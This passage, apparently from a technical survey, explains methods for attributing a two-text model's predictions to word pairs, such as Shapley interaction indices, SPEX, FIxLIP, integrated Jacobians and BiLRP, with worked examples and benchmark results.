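Two sentences can also be nearly identical but differ in one important phrase. Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, built a dataset of 1,000 nearly identical sentence pairs for the task of marking the phrases that differ in meaning. They changed one or more phrases in each pair, and 57% of the pairs differ in meaning.

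Three of their methods use the vectors of a dual encoder. SHAP and LIME score each word of the second sentence by its contribution to the dissimilarity of the two vectors, and words that score above a threshold count as different. The same procedure is then applied with the sentences swapped. The third method replaces words instead of removing them. It substitutes every run of words from the first sentence into every possible position in the second and records how much the second sentence's similarity to the first rises.

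Take "the bird flies fast over the hill" and "the car rides fast over the hill", with an invented similarity of 0.6. Replacing "the car rides" with "the bird flies" makes the sentences identical, so the similarity rises to 1.0, and each of the three replaced words receives a gain of 0.4. A word collects many such gains, $g_1$ to $g_n$, ordered from the shortest replacement to the longest, and its final score is

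$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_i}{i}$$

so that short replacements count more. Like LEMON's copied words, the replacements test what would happen if the texts agreed.

The table gives the best overall result for each method, as an F1 score between 0 and 1.

| Method | All pairs | Pairs with a difference | Pairs without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
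| Replacement, small encoder | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Replacement, large commercial encoder | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa trained on the task | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Mark nothing | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mark every word absent from the other sentence | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

SHAP did worse overall than marking nothing. On pairs that differed in meaning, marking every new word beat all the encoder-based methods, but it failed on almost every pair where the new words meant the same as the old ones.

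A low score here doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. In one pair, which contrasts "Following the Civil War" with "Before the Civil War", SHAP marked only a comma and a full stop. If SHAP was right about the encoder, changing "following" to "before" barely affected the encoder's output, and no faithful explanation could have highlighted that change. Lozano and colleagues blame the encoders' lack of sensitivity to small changes. Replacement was still useful for detecting paraphrases. When they accepted a pair as a paraphrase only if the vectors were similar and replacement found no differing phrase, accuracy on a set of deceptively similar pairs rose from 72.0% to 80.8% with one encoder and from 79.5% to 86.8% with another.

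Whole documents are harder. Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, defined the task of giving every word a score for how far its meaning departs from the other document. For the best of their unsupervised methods, DiffAlign, an encoder processes each document separately, and the score of a word is

$$\mathrm{diff}(a_i) = 1 - \max_j \cos\big(h(a_i), h(b_j)\big)$$

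where $h$ is the word's vector. A word with a close counterpart anywhere in the other document scores near 0. DiffAlign compares texts and does not explain any particular prediction, but its output has the same form, a list of scores for each text.

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *SwissGov-RSD*, tested this and other methods on real documents. Students compared the English, German, French and Italian versions of 224 Swiss government web pages and marked where they differ, on a scale from 1 for a minor detail to 5 for unrelated content. Some differences are whole missing paragraphs. On an earlier benchmark assembled artificially from short sentences, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had a rank correlation with the human labels of about 80, where 100 is perfect. On the government pages, its correlation fell to between 1 and 5. DiffAlign's correlation also fell, but its best encoders still reached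 21 for German, 12 for French and 26 for Italian. The labels of two human annotators correlated at 56, 44 and 65 on the pages they shared.

The large language models in this test date from 2024, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. Some of the failures were also formatting errors, as 7.4% of the fine-tuned model's outputs had the wrong number of labels for the text. Even so, the gap between the two benchmarks is a reason not to trust results from short, artificial pairs.

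### Which word answers to which

None of these methods identifies which word in the other text a word interacts with. With one text fixed, Model 1 and Model 2 from the four-word example still produce the same two lists, with a score of 1 for every word.

Some of these methods find a word's counterpart in the other text but leave it out of the explanation. DiffAlign finds the closest counterpart of each word but keeps only the similarity, and the replacement method tries "the bird flies" against "the car rides" but credits the gain to the words of one sentence. Thorne and colleagues concluded in 2019 that entailment should be explained by comparing pairs of words, and Kim and colleagues hoped for tags that align words across the sentences. *Interpretable Entity Matching with WYM*, a later paper by Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues from the Landmark Explanation group, describes a matcher whose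 basic features are pairs of similar terms from the two records.

For an existing model, identifying a word's partner requires changing the other text as well. In Model 1, $a_1$ scores 1 when B is whole. Removing $b_2$ leaves that score at 1, but removing $b_1$ lowers it to 0, so $b_1$ is the partner.

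## Pair scores from removing words

To find a word's partner, a program has to remove words from both texts. The simplest pair score is one mixed difference, with all the other words left in place. It takes four runs of the model and works for any model that accepts an edited input and returns a number, even one available only through a company's online interface. Scoring all 56 cross-text pairs in the guitar and banjo example takes 72 runs, because the pairs share the run on the intact texts and the 15 runs with one word missing.

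Measuring the mixed difference in a single context can be misleading, though. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Any two of these words have a mixed difference of 1 if the third is present and 0 if it is absent.

### Averaging over contexts

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words in both texts, and let $S$ be a set of words that contains neither $i$ nor $j$. The mixed difference in the context $S$ is

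$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \big[v(S,i,j) - v(S,j)\big] - \big[v(S,i) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S,i)$ is the output with only $i$ and the words of $S$ present. The first bracket is what $i$ adds when $j$ is there, and the second is what it adds when $j$ is missing.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens described in 1999, is a weighted average of these differences:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

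The weights make the index equal to the average mixed difference over many random sets of other words to keep. Each draw first picks how many words to keep, with every number from 0 to $n-2$ equally likely, then picks a random set of that size.

Other versions weight the contexts differently. For two 10-word texts, each pair leaves 18 other words, and the table gives the percentage of the total weight on contexts that contain 0, 9 or all 18 of them.

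| Index | 0 words kept | 9 words kept | 18 words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 10.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.4 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Banzhaf | under 0.001 | 18.5 | under 0.001 |

The Shapley interaction index treats all context sizes alike, but adding its pair scores to ordinary Shapley values does not give a meaningful total. In the three-word case, each pair scores 1/2 and each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the three pairs and three words add up to 2.5, while the output is 1.

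The Shapley-Taylor index (2020) restores completeness. A word's own score is its effect on an otherwise empty input, and the index divides the rest among the pairs. The three words then score 0 each and the three pairs 1/3 each, for a total of 1. However, the index gives the most weight to nearly empty texts, which look least like real language.

Faith-Shap (2023) fits a formula with one term for each word and one for each pair to the model's outputs. It chooses the formula that fits best, under its own weighting of the subsets, among those that match the output exactly for the full and the empty input. In the three-word case, each pair scores 1/2 and each word −1/6, again with a total of 1. The pair scores alone add up to 3/2 because the formula has no term for three words at once. The negative word scores correct for this excess and don't mean that any word lowers the output.

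The Banzhaf version weights every subset equally, as if a coin toss decided whether each other word stays. Its scores are the closest fit over all subsets, but they don't satisfy completeness. In the three-word case, the formula returns 7/8 for the full input instead of 1. The coin tosses for one text are independent of those for the other, so sampling takes much less computation for some models.

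The four versions give different scores only when three or more words interact. In Model 1 from the four-word example, all four give 1 to the pairs $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$ and 0 to the rest.

### Scores with a direction

A mixed difference is the same for "guitar" with "banjo" as for "banjo" with "guitar". Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, proposed bivariate Shapley values, which need not be symmetric. The score of word $i$ given word $j$ is

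$$B_{i|j} = \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\ j \in S}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

This is the ordinary Shapley value formula for $i$, restricted to contexts that already contain $j$. In terms of orders of arrival, it counts what $i$ adds if $j$ arrives before $i$, and zero otherwise.

Masoomi and colleagues give the example of the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", which a recurrent network classified as negative. Ordinary Shapley values suggest that "surprisingly" pushed the prediction strongly towards positive. The directional scores show that "surprisingly" has no influence when "worst" is present, but "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present. "Awful" and "worst" each have no influence when the other is present, so Masoomi and colleagues call them interchangeable. The same pattern would appear in a sentence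 pair if either of two words in the evidence were enough to refute the claim.

A high directional score is harder to interpret than a zero. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, give a small example in which a word's score given another word includes half of the first word's individual effect, even if the two don't interact. Suppose "nobody" in a hypothesis raises the probability of contradiction by 0.4 whatever the premise contains. Its score is then 0.2 given "guitar" or any other premise word. Bivariate Shapley values measure what a word still contributes when another is present. They reveal redundancy well, but confirming a match between two words requires a mixed difference.

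### Counting the model runs

Two 10-word texts have 100 cross-text pairs and 190 pairs in all. An exact index needs the model's output for every subset of the 20 words, or $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ runs. Even the 32,768 runs for the running example would be wasteful when explaining thousands of predictions.

Sampling reduces the number of model runs. For one pair, a program can draw random contexts, run the model four times in each and average the mixed differences. Using 200 contexts takes 800 runs, and halving the random error takes four times as many. Sampling is sensible for testing one suspected match, but testing 100 pairs at 200 contexts each would take 80,000 runs.

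Regression uses each run for all pairs at once. The program draws random subsets of the 20 words, runs the model on each and fits

$$\hat v(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

where $M$ is the set of words that stay and $e_{ij}$ is the pair score. This is LIME's linear formula with pair terms added. It has 211 coefficients for two 10-word texts, so it needs at least 211 runs and in practice several times as many. The way the program draws or weights the subsets determines which index it estimates. Tossing a fair coin for each word gives Banzhaf scores, and Shapley-type weights give Faith-Shap.

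Leaving out the 90 within-text pairs reduces the formula to 121 coefficients. If the program tosses the coins independently, this doesn't bias the cross-text scores, although the omitted effects add noise. The within-text pairs are worth including if the explanation must predict the model's output, because words in the same sentence, such as "not" and "good", can interact as strongly as words in different texts.

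### Inputs with hundreds of words

Even listing the word pairs is burdensome for a query and a 500-word document. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of earlier interaction indices at about 20 inputs and introduces a method for about 1,000. The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few groups of words have a sizeable joint effect.

SPEX rewrites the model's output as a Fourier sum:

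$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle} F(k)$$

Here $m$ lists which words are present, $k$ is a group of words of any size, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts the group's words that are present. Each group adds its coefficient $F(k)$ when that count is even and subtracts it when the count is odd. A pair's Banzhaf score is four times its coefficient. If only "guitar" and "banjo" vary, their coefficient is 0.15, the same amount by which LIME's formula was off on every output in the earlier example.

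The search works because SPEX designs its masks instead of drawing them freely. With a suitable design, many coefficients combine into one sum that can be measured, and because few coefficients are large, the sum is likely to contain at most one large one. Shifting the masks then flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on the words in its group. An algorithm for decoding error-correcting codes recovers the group from this pattern, even when the outputs are noisy.

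On inputs too long for the older indices, SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than single-word methods did. The experiment closest to comparing two texts treated whole sentences as units and used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations only list the necessary sentences, while SPEX describes how they combine. The match is therefore stronger evidence that SPEX chose the right sentences than that the model combined them.

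SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this roughly tenfold by also assuming that when a group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In samples of film reviews and captioned images, dropping one member from a strong group left another strong group more than 80% of the time. A match that needs both words fits this assumption because its Fourier sum also contains a term for each word alone.

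ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees without running the model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve prediction quality. On four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15% to 25% better than a linear formula's. One of these datasets contains images paired with captions, with 60 to 85 image patches and words per input. On that dataset, ProxySPEX reached the same quality as SPEX in about a fifth of the running time.

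Both methods can return interactions among four or five words, which pair scores would spread over several pairs. But neither paper tested a model that labels or scores two texts. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the interactions are not sparse. A reranker that adds up many weak matches between a query and a long document could well be such a case.

### Sampling the two inputs separately

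A dual encoder allows a shortcut that doesn't depend on sparsity. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) develops it for CLIP and related models, which encode an image and a caption separately and return the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Its method, FIxLIP, treats the image patches and caption tokens as players in one game. The value of a subset is the similarity the model returns when only those patches and tokens are visible. FIxLIP sets hidden patches to zero and excludes hidden tokens from the text encoder's attention.

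The explanation is the regression formula given above, with terms for single tokens and patches, for pairs within each input and for pairs across the two. FIxLIP chooses these terms to minimise

$$\sum_{M} p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\,\big(v(M) - \hat v(M)\big)^2$$

Each token or patch stays visible with probability $p$. Setting $p = 0.5$ gives the Banzhaf scores described earlier. At $p = 0.7$, the fit concentrates on inputs that still resemble real images and captions, but only 9% of the masks hide both members of a given pair, compared with 25% at $p = 0.5$.

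FIxLIP draws one set of masks for the image and another for the caption. The model encodes the two inputs separately, so FIxLIP can encode each masked version once and then compare every masked image with every masked caption. With a thousand masks for each input, 2,000 encodings give a million similarity scores. Each masked caption occurs in a thousand of these scores, so they are not independent. According to the paper's bounds, they estimate the fitting error about as precisely as between 500 and a million independent samples would. Reusing the encodings made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster.

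The same procedure would work for a dual encoder that compares two texts. The game and the weighting also apply to a joint encoder, but the shortcut does not, because a joint encoder has to process every combination of masked texts separately.

Baniecki and colleagues tested FIxLIP on 1,000 image–caption pairs with an insertion and deletion test. For every possible subset size, they looked for the subsets of patches and tokens with the highest and lowest similarity predicted by the explanation. They ran the model on both and added up the differences. FIxLIP separated these subsets better than two single-token methods and XCLIP, the gradient-based pair method of Moeller and colleagues. It did best with $p = 0.7$ when at least half of the input remained, and with $p = 0.3$ when less remained. The test somewhat favours FIxLIP because it uses the same kind of masked inputs that FIxLIP is fitted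 to.

A second test, the pointing game, comes closer to measuring which part of one input corresponds to which part of the other. It combines four pictures into a grid and pairs them with a caption that names one to four of the objects. An explanation scores well if, for example, it links "banana" positively to the banana's patches and negatively to the patches of other objects. An explanation with random scores would get 0.25.

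| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (gradients, single scores) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Single scores work tolerably when the caption names one object and fall close to chance when it names four, so the failure expected from the four-word example also occurs in a real model. XCLIP beats FIxLIP when the caption names two or more objects, although it did poorly on insertion and deletion. Baniecki and colleagues suspect that it did poorly there because it leaves out single effects and pairs within one input. The better method therefore depends on whether the user wants to predict the output or find the matches. The pointing game also relies on the model matching words and pictures correctly,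 which it may not do. In one example, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to an image patch showing the word "dollar".

### Splitting an existing score

The metagame work of 2026 splits a single-word score into contributions from the other words. It starts with any method that gives word $i$ an attribution, and recomputes that attribution with some of the other words hidden. This defines a game in which the other words are the players and the attribution of $i$ is the output. The Shapley value of word $j$ in this game is its influence on the score of $i$. These influences, plus the attribution of $i$ when all other words are hidden, add up to the original score.

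If the original scores are Shapley values, the influence of $j$ on $i$ is half the Shapley-Taylor index, and so is the influence of $i$ on $j$. With gradient-based methods, the two can differ. For example, in the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, integrated gradients assign a third of the interaction to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. The difference between the two directions thus comes partly from how the attribution method divides credit, and may not reflect the model itself.

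Baniecki and colleagues applied the metagame to Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The underlying scores came from AttnLRP, which passes the output back through the network's layers and divides it among the input tokens. They averaged the scores over up to 100 tokens of the model's answer.

One prompt asked whether a recipe was suitable for a vegan guest and then gave a recipe containing "honey butter". The words "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" had the highest single scores, and the metagame also highlighted the pairs "is" with "vegan" and "honey" with "butter". Each pair lies within one part of the prompt. The highlighted pairs do not include the match that decides the answer, between "vegan" in the question and "butter" in the recipe. In a radiology report, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but the presence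 of "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism".

The study covered 21 prompts, each with two to four word pairs that people had marked as belonging together, and found no significant differences between model sizes. It presents this part as a qualitative showcase and did not test whether the scores reflect what Gemma computes. The evidence from image–caption models is stronger. On CLIP with four objects, a single-score attention method scored 0.25 in the pointing game, which is chance level, and its metagame version scored 0.90. On the same model, FIxLIP scored 0.79 and XCLIP scored 0.86.

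### Probability or log-odds

All these scores depend on the scale of the output. Classifiers usually add up evidence as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. In each row of the table below, either word alone adds 2 to the log-odds and both together add 4, so the words don't interact on that scale.

| Log-odds with neither, one, both | Probabilities | Mixed difference in probability |
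|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
| −4, −2, 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 |

In the first row, the second word can raise the probability only a little because it is already high, so the words look redundant. In the last row, the first word barely moves a probability near zero and the second moves it a lot, so the words seem to depend on each other. The rows differ only in their starting point. Words can also show an interaction in log-odds but not in probability. For example, if the probability is 0.5 with neither word, 0.7 with either one and 0.9 with both, the mixed difference is zero for the probabilities but about 0.5 for the log-odds.

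Log-odds are the better default for finding matches, because they remove interactions that the conversion to probabilities creates. Probabilities are appropriate when a decision depends on them, such as when a system rejects claims above a fixed threshold. If neither word has any effect without the other, as with "guitar" and "banjo", the mixed difference is positive on both scales, and on any other that preserves the order of the outputs. Multiplying the output by a positive constant scales every pair score equally, so their ranking doesn't change. FIxLIP, for example, explains CLIP's similarity multiplied by about 100.

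### Deleting, masking or replacing

Removing words from both texts at once distorts the input more than removing them from one. Without "guitar" and "banjo", the first text of the running example is ungrammatical, and the second, "a man playing on the floor", is fluent but could now mean that the man is playing a game. A change in the output may reflect either of these effects rather than the lost match between the two words.

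A mask token shows that something is missing, but many models weren't trained on text that contains one. Replacing words with other words can hide a real interaction. Suppose the program replaces "guitar" with "piano" and "banjo" with "violin". All four versions of the pair still name two different instruments, so the probability of contradiction might stay at 0.9, and the mixed difference would be 0 instead of 0.6. That score would be correct for its reference input, because the prediction depends on the two instruments being different and not on which instruments they are. A user who expected the score to show whether the instruments matter at all would wrongly conclude that they don't.

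The choice of index affects how unnatural the inputs become. The Shapley interaction index gives contexts with none of the other words as much weight as contexts with half of them. FIxLIP's $p$ was designed for this problem. At $p = 0.7$, an average of 14 out of 20 words remain.

Baniecki and colleagues tested how the removal method affects their metagame scores on two image–caption models, comparing deleting words, hiding them from attention and substituting a filler token. The pointing-game results changed by at most 0.05. However, the captions in that test only name objects, so there is little grammar to break, and full sentences may well be more sensitive. Repeating the calculation with a second removal method doubles the computation but shows which pairs keep their high scores under both.

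## Pair scores for models that encode each text separately

Because a dual encoder combines the two texts only at the end, integrated Jacobians can calculate pair scores from the model's gradients, without removing any words. They extend integrated gradients from one input to two. Another method, BiLRP, traces the similarity score back through the network layer by layer. Unlike word removal, both methods need access to the model's internals.

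### From a mixed difference to a matrix

Möller and colleagues derived integrated Jacobians from the mixed difference between two whole texts and their references:

$$D = f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ each hold one text's token vectors, joined into a single list of numbers, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are padding sequences of the same lengths. The score is the dot product of the two sentence vectors, $f(a,b) = \sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b)$.

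The difference between two values of a function equals the integral of its derivative from one to the other. Applying this rule to each text in turn gives a double integral:

$$D = \sum_{i,j} \int_{r_b}^{b}\!\int_{r_a}^{a} \frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\; dx_i\, dy_j$$

The mixed derivative inside the integral is a mixed difference for tiny changes. It measures how much the effect of $x_i$ on the score changes when $y_j$ moves slightly.

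The next step works only for dual encoders. Since $g$ depends only on the first text and $h$ only on the second, the double integral separates into products of single integrals:

$$D = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \int_{r_a}^{a} \frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\, dx_i \;\int_{r_b}^{b} \frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}\, dy_j$$

In a joint encoder, every token's vector depends on both texts, and this separation fails.

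Each integral follows a straight line from the reference to the real text, as in integrated gradients. For the first text, this leads to the quantity

$$J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

and $J^b$ has the same form for the second. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, with one row for each number in the sentence vector and one column for each number in the input. The integrated Jacobian is the average of this table over the line. The score for one number from each text is then

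$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \,\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\Big)\, (b - r_b)_j$$

and all the scores together add up to $D$.

Each of these scores is for a pair of numbers, one from a token in each sentence. With 768 numbers per token, a common size, there are about 33 million scores for the guitar and banjo sentences. Adding up the scores for each pair of tokens gives an 8-by-7 matrix, with one score for each of the 56 cross-text pairs.

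The matrix is different for the two models from the four-word example. For Model 1 it has ones at $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$ and zeros elsewhere, and for Model 2 the ones are at $a_1b_2$ and $a_2b_1$.

### A worked example

Those two models contain no interactions within a text. In an example with one, the first text has two words with the values $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 3$, which the encoder multiplies. The second text is a single word with the value $b = 0.5$, which the encoder passes on unchanged. The references are zero. The score is $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$.

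On the line from zero to the real text, the two words have the values $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. The gradient of their product with respect to $a_1$ is the other word's value, $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5. With respect to $a_2$ it is $2\alpha$, which averages 1. The gradient for $b$ is always 1. So the pair scores are

$$A_{1b} = 2 \times 1.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5 \qquad\qquad A_{2b} = 3 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$$

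They add up to 3, as they should. But the score depends on all three words together, and the matrix splits this three-way effect equally between two pairs. Word removal, with the remaining word left in place, would give each pair a mixed difference of 3, or 6 in total. A model that adds $1.5$ for each of two independent matches would produce the same matrix.

Real encoders have the same ambiguity. When Möller and colleagues found that an encoder had matched "not ... good" with "bad", the matrix showed separate scores for "not" with "bad" and "good" with "bad". A reader who knows English can guess that the encoder first combined "not" with "good", but the matrix doesn't show this.

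Adding up a row of the matrix gives one score per word:

$$\sum_j A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \sum_k J^a_{ki}\,\big[h_k(b) - h_k(r_b)\big]$$

If the reference has a sentence vector of zero, the last term disappears, leaving the integrated-gradients score of word $i$ with the second text held fixed. In the example, the row sums are 1.5 and 1.5 and the column sum is 3, the same scores integrated gradients would give if applied to one text at a time. The matrix thus contains both lists of single-word scores and shows how each score divides among the words of the other text. If the reference vector isn't zero, the row sum is the word's contribution to the similarity with $b$ minus its contribution to the similarity with a blank text.

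### Making the total exact

For a dot product, the mixed difference simplifies to

$$D = \big(g(a) - g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b) - h(r_b)\big)$$

The matrix therefore always explains the similarity between the two sentence vectors after subtracting each sentence's reference vector. This similarity equals the model's own score only if both reference vectors are zero, and inputs that an encoder maps to zero are hard to find.

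Möller and colleagues solved this by changing the model. They subtracted the reference's vector from every sentence vector, so that padding gets a zero vector. They replaced the cosine with the dot product, because the cosine is undefined for a zero vector. These changes alter the model's scores, so they fine-tuned the altered model on a semantic textual similarity benchmark.

The table shows the rank correlation between each model's pair scores and human similarity ratings. The first two models are ready-made sentence encoders, and the other three started as general language models.

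| Encoder | Standard, cosine | Altered, cosine | Altered, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distilRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distilRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

Möller and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest, because the best altered model is only 1.7 points below its standard version. But that comparison uses the cosine for both models, while the exact pair scores add up to the dot product. With the dot product, the correlation is 82.6, which is 5 points below the standard model. Unlike the cosine, the dot product also has no natural maximum, because the dot product of a sentence with itself need not be 1.

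Fine-tuning has another drawback for anyone investigating a model already in use, because the explanation is exact for the fine-tuned model, which may match words differently from the original.

### Using an unmodified model

*Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, a 2024 follow-up by the same three researchers, addresses this. The approximate version does not change the model. It assumes that the three terms with a reference are close to zero, so the matrix sums to roughly $f(a,b)$. According to Opitz and colleagues, the approximate scores correlate well enough with the exact ones to be useful.

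The assumption fails when padding is noticeably similar to real text. Suppose two sentences have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.3 with padding. If a Siamese encoder uses cosine similarity and both references are the same padding sequence, the last term is 1, since any vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. The matrix entries then sum to $0.8 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 1 = 1.2$, which is 50% more than the score.

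In that case the matrix still correctly explains the shifted vectors' similarity, and the ranking of the pairs may still be informative, but a pair score of 0.4 is no longer half of the model's score. Checking the assumption takes only two extra encodings, one for each reference.

### What the scores look like in practice

A program approximates each integral with an average over a finite number of points on the line. At every point, it computes a gradient for each number in the sentence vector. With 50 points and 768 numbers, that makes 38,400 gradients per text and 76,800 per pair, although a graphics processor can calculate many at once. The Jacobian of one text doesn't depend on the other text, so a search engine could compute it once for a document and reuse it for every query.

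How many points are enough depends on where the explanation stops. It can go all the way back to the input, or it can divide the score among the token vectors of a later layer. Möller and colleagues measured the gap between the sum of the matrix and the actual score:

| Encoder | Explained at | Points on the line | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | layer 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| S-MPNet | layer 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
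| S-MPNet | earlier layers | 2,500 | not yet shrinking |
| RoBERTa | input | 2,500 | 0.01 |

The error has to vanish eventually as the number of points increases, but for the early layers of S-MPNet this would take more computing power than was available. The required number of points has to be determined separately for each model, because it differs between S-MPNet and RoBERTa even though they have the same number of layers.

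Stopping at a later layer takes less computation but makes the scores harder to interpret. By layer 9, attention has mixed information from the whole sentence into every token's vector. A high score for "guitar" and "banjo" then means that the vectors at these two positions match, but the vector at "guitar" may also contain information about "electric" or "stage".

Explaining the score at the last layer is not a good idea either. In an encoder that averages its final token vectors, this amounts to multiplying those vectors with each other. In S-MPNet, about 95% of the resulting scores were positive, whereas at layer 11, just before the output, 38% were negative. In one pair, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and lowered the similarity. Its scores were negative at layers 7 and 11, but this effect did not appear at the output layer.

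Displaying only the highest-scoring pairs in the matrix can misrepresent the prediction. Möller and colleagues ranked the pairs in each of 1,000 examples by absolute score and added up their scores, starting with the largest. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the prediction on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. In many examples, the top pairs therefore added up to more than the prediction or to a negative number, and the remaining pairs made up the difference. They had to include 78% of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points.

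For the guitar and banjo sentences, 5% is about three pairs and 78% is about 44. A figure that highlights the three strongest matches may well show the most important ones, but it can't account for the score. It should at least include the share of the total that the highlighted pairs cover.

The highest-scoring pairs mostly involved nouns and verbs. Different encoders sometimes produced very different matrices for the same two sentences even when the encoders' scores agreed, so an explanation of one encoder is of little use for understanding another.

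### BiLRP

Eberle and colleagues proposed BiLRP in 2020, three years before integrated Jacobians. They first considered a simpler method, which they call Hessian × Product. It multiplies two input numbers by the mixed derivative of the score at the real input:

$$R_{ij} = a_i\, b_j\, \frac{\partial^2 f(a,b)}{\partial a_i\,\partial b_j}$$

For networks whose output doubles when the input doubles, these scores add up to the similarity. But gradients in deep networks can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, and this noise grows with every layer.

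Integrated Jacobians reduce the noise by averaging over many points. BiLRP instead changes how the network passes the score backwards. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with an output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each of those shares again, until it reaches the input. If unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and a connection of weight $w_{jk}$ to unit $k$, its share of $k$'s relevance is

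$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{j'k})}\; R_k \qquad\qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

The parameter $\gamma$ gives extra weight to positive contributions. Suppose a unit has a value of 2 because one input contributed 3 and another −1. With $\gamma = 0$, the shares are 3 and −1. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive contribution counts double, so the inputs split the 2 in proportion to 6 and −1 and receive 2.4 and −0.4. The shares still sum to 2, but both are smaller in magnitude.

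Tracing a pair of units back through every layer would require a table with an entry for every two units in the network. Eberle and colleagues proved that a much cheaper procedure gives the same result:

1. Encode both texts, which gives two sentence vectors with $m = 1, \dots, h$ numbers each.
2. For each number $m$ in the first vector, run LRP back to the input. This gives a relevance $R^a_{im}$ for each input $i$.
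3. Do the same for the second text, which gives $R^b_{jm}$.
4. Multiply and add up: $R_{ij} = \sum_m R^a_{im}\, R^b_{jm}$.

The procedure takes $2h$ backward passes, or 1,536 for a sentence vector with 768 numbers. With $\gamma = 0$, BiLRP is the same as Hessian × Product. In networks that use only simple rectifier units and have no bias terms (constants added inside a layer), its scores add up exactly to the similarity. BiLRP needs no padding text as a reference because its derivation uses a separate reference point at each layer.

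Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer, counting the matches between two random sequences of six digits. They trained a small network until its squared error was 0.001, then compared each method's 6-by-6 matrix with the true matches. Two crude baselines did badly. One multiplied the inputs without using the model, and the other used only the squared mixed derivative. Hessian × Product came much closer to the truth but added spurious negative scores. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ removed most of these and agreed best with the true matches, measured by the average cosine between the matrices.

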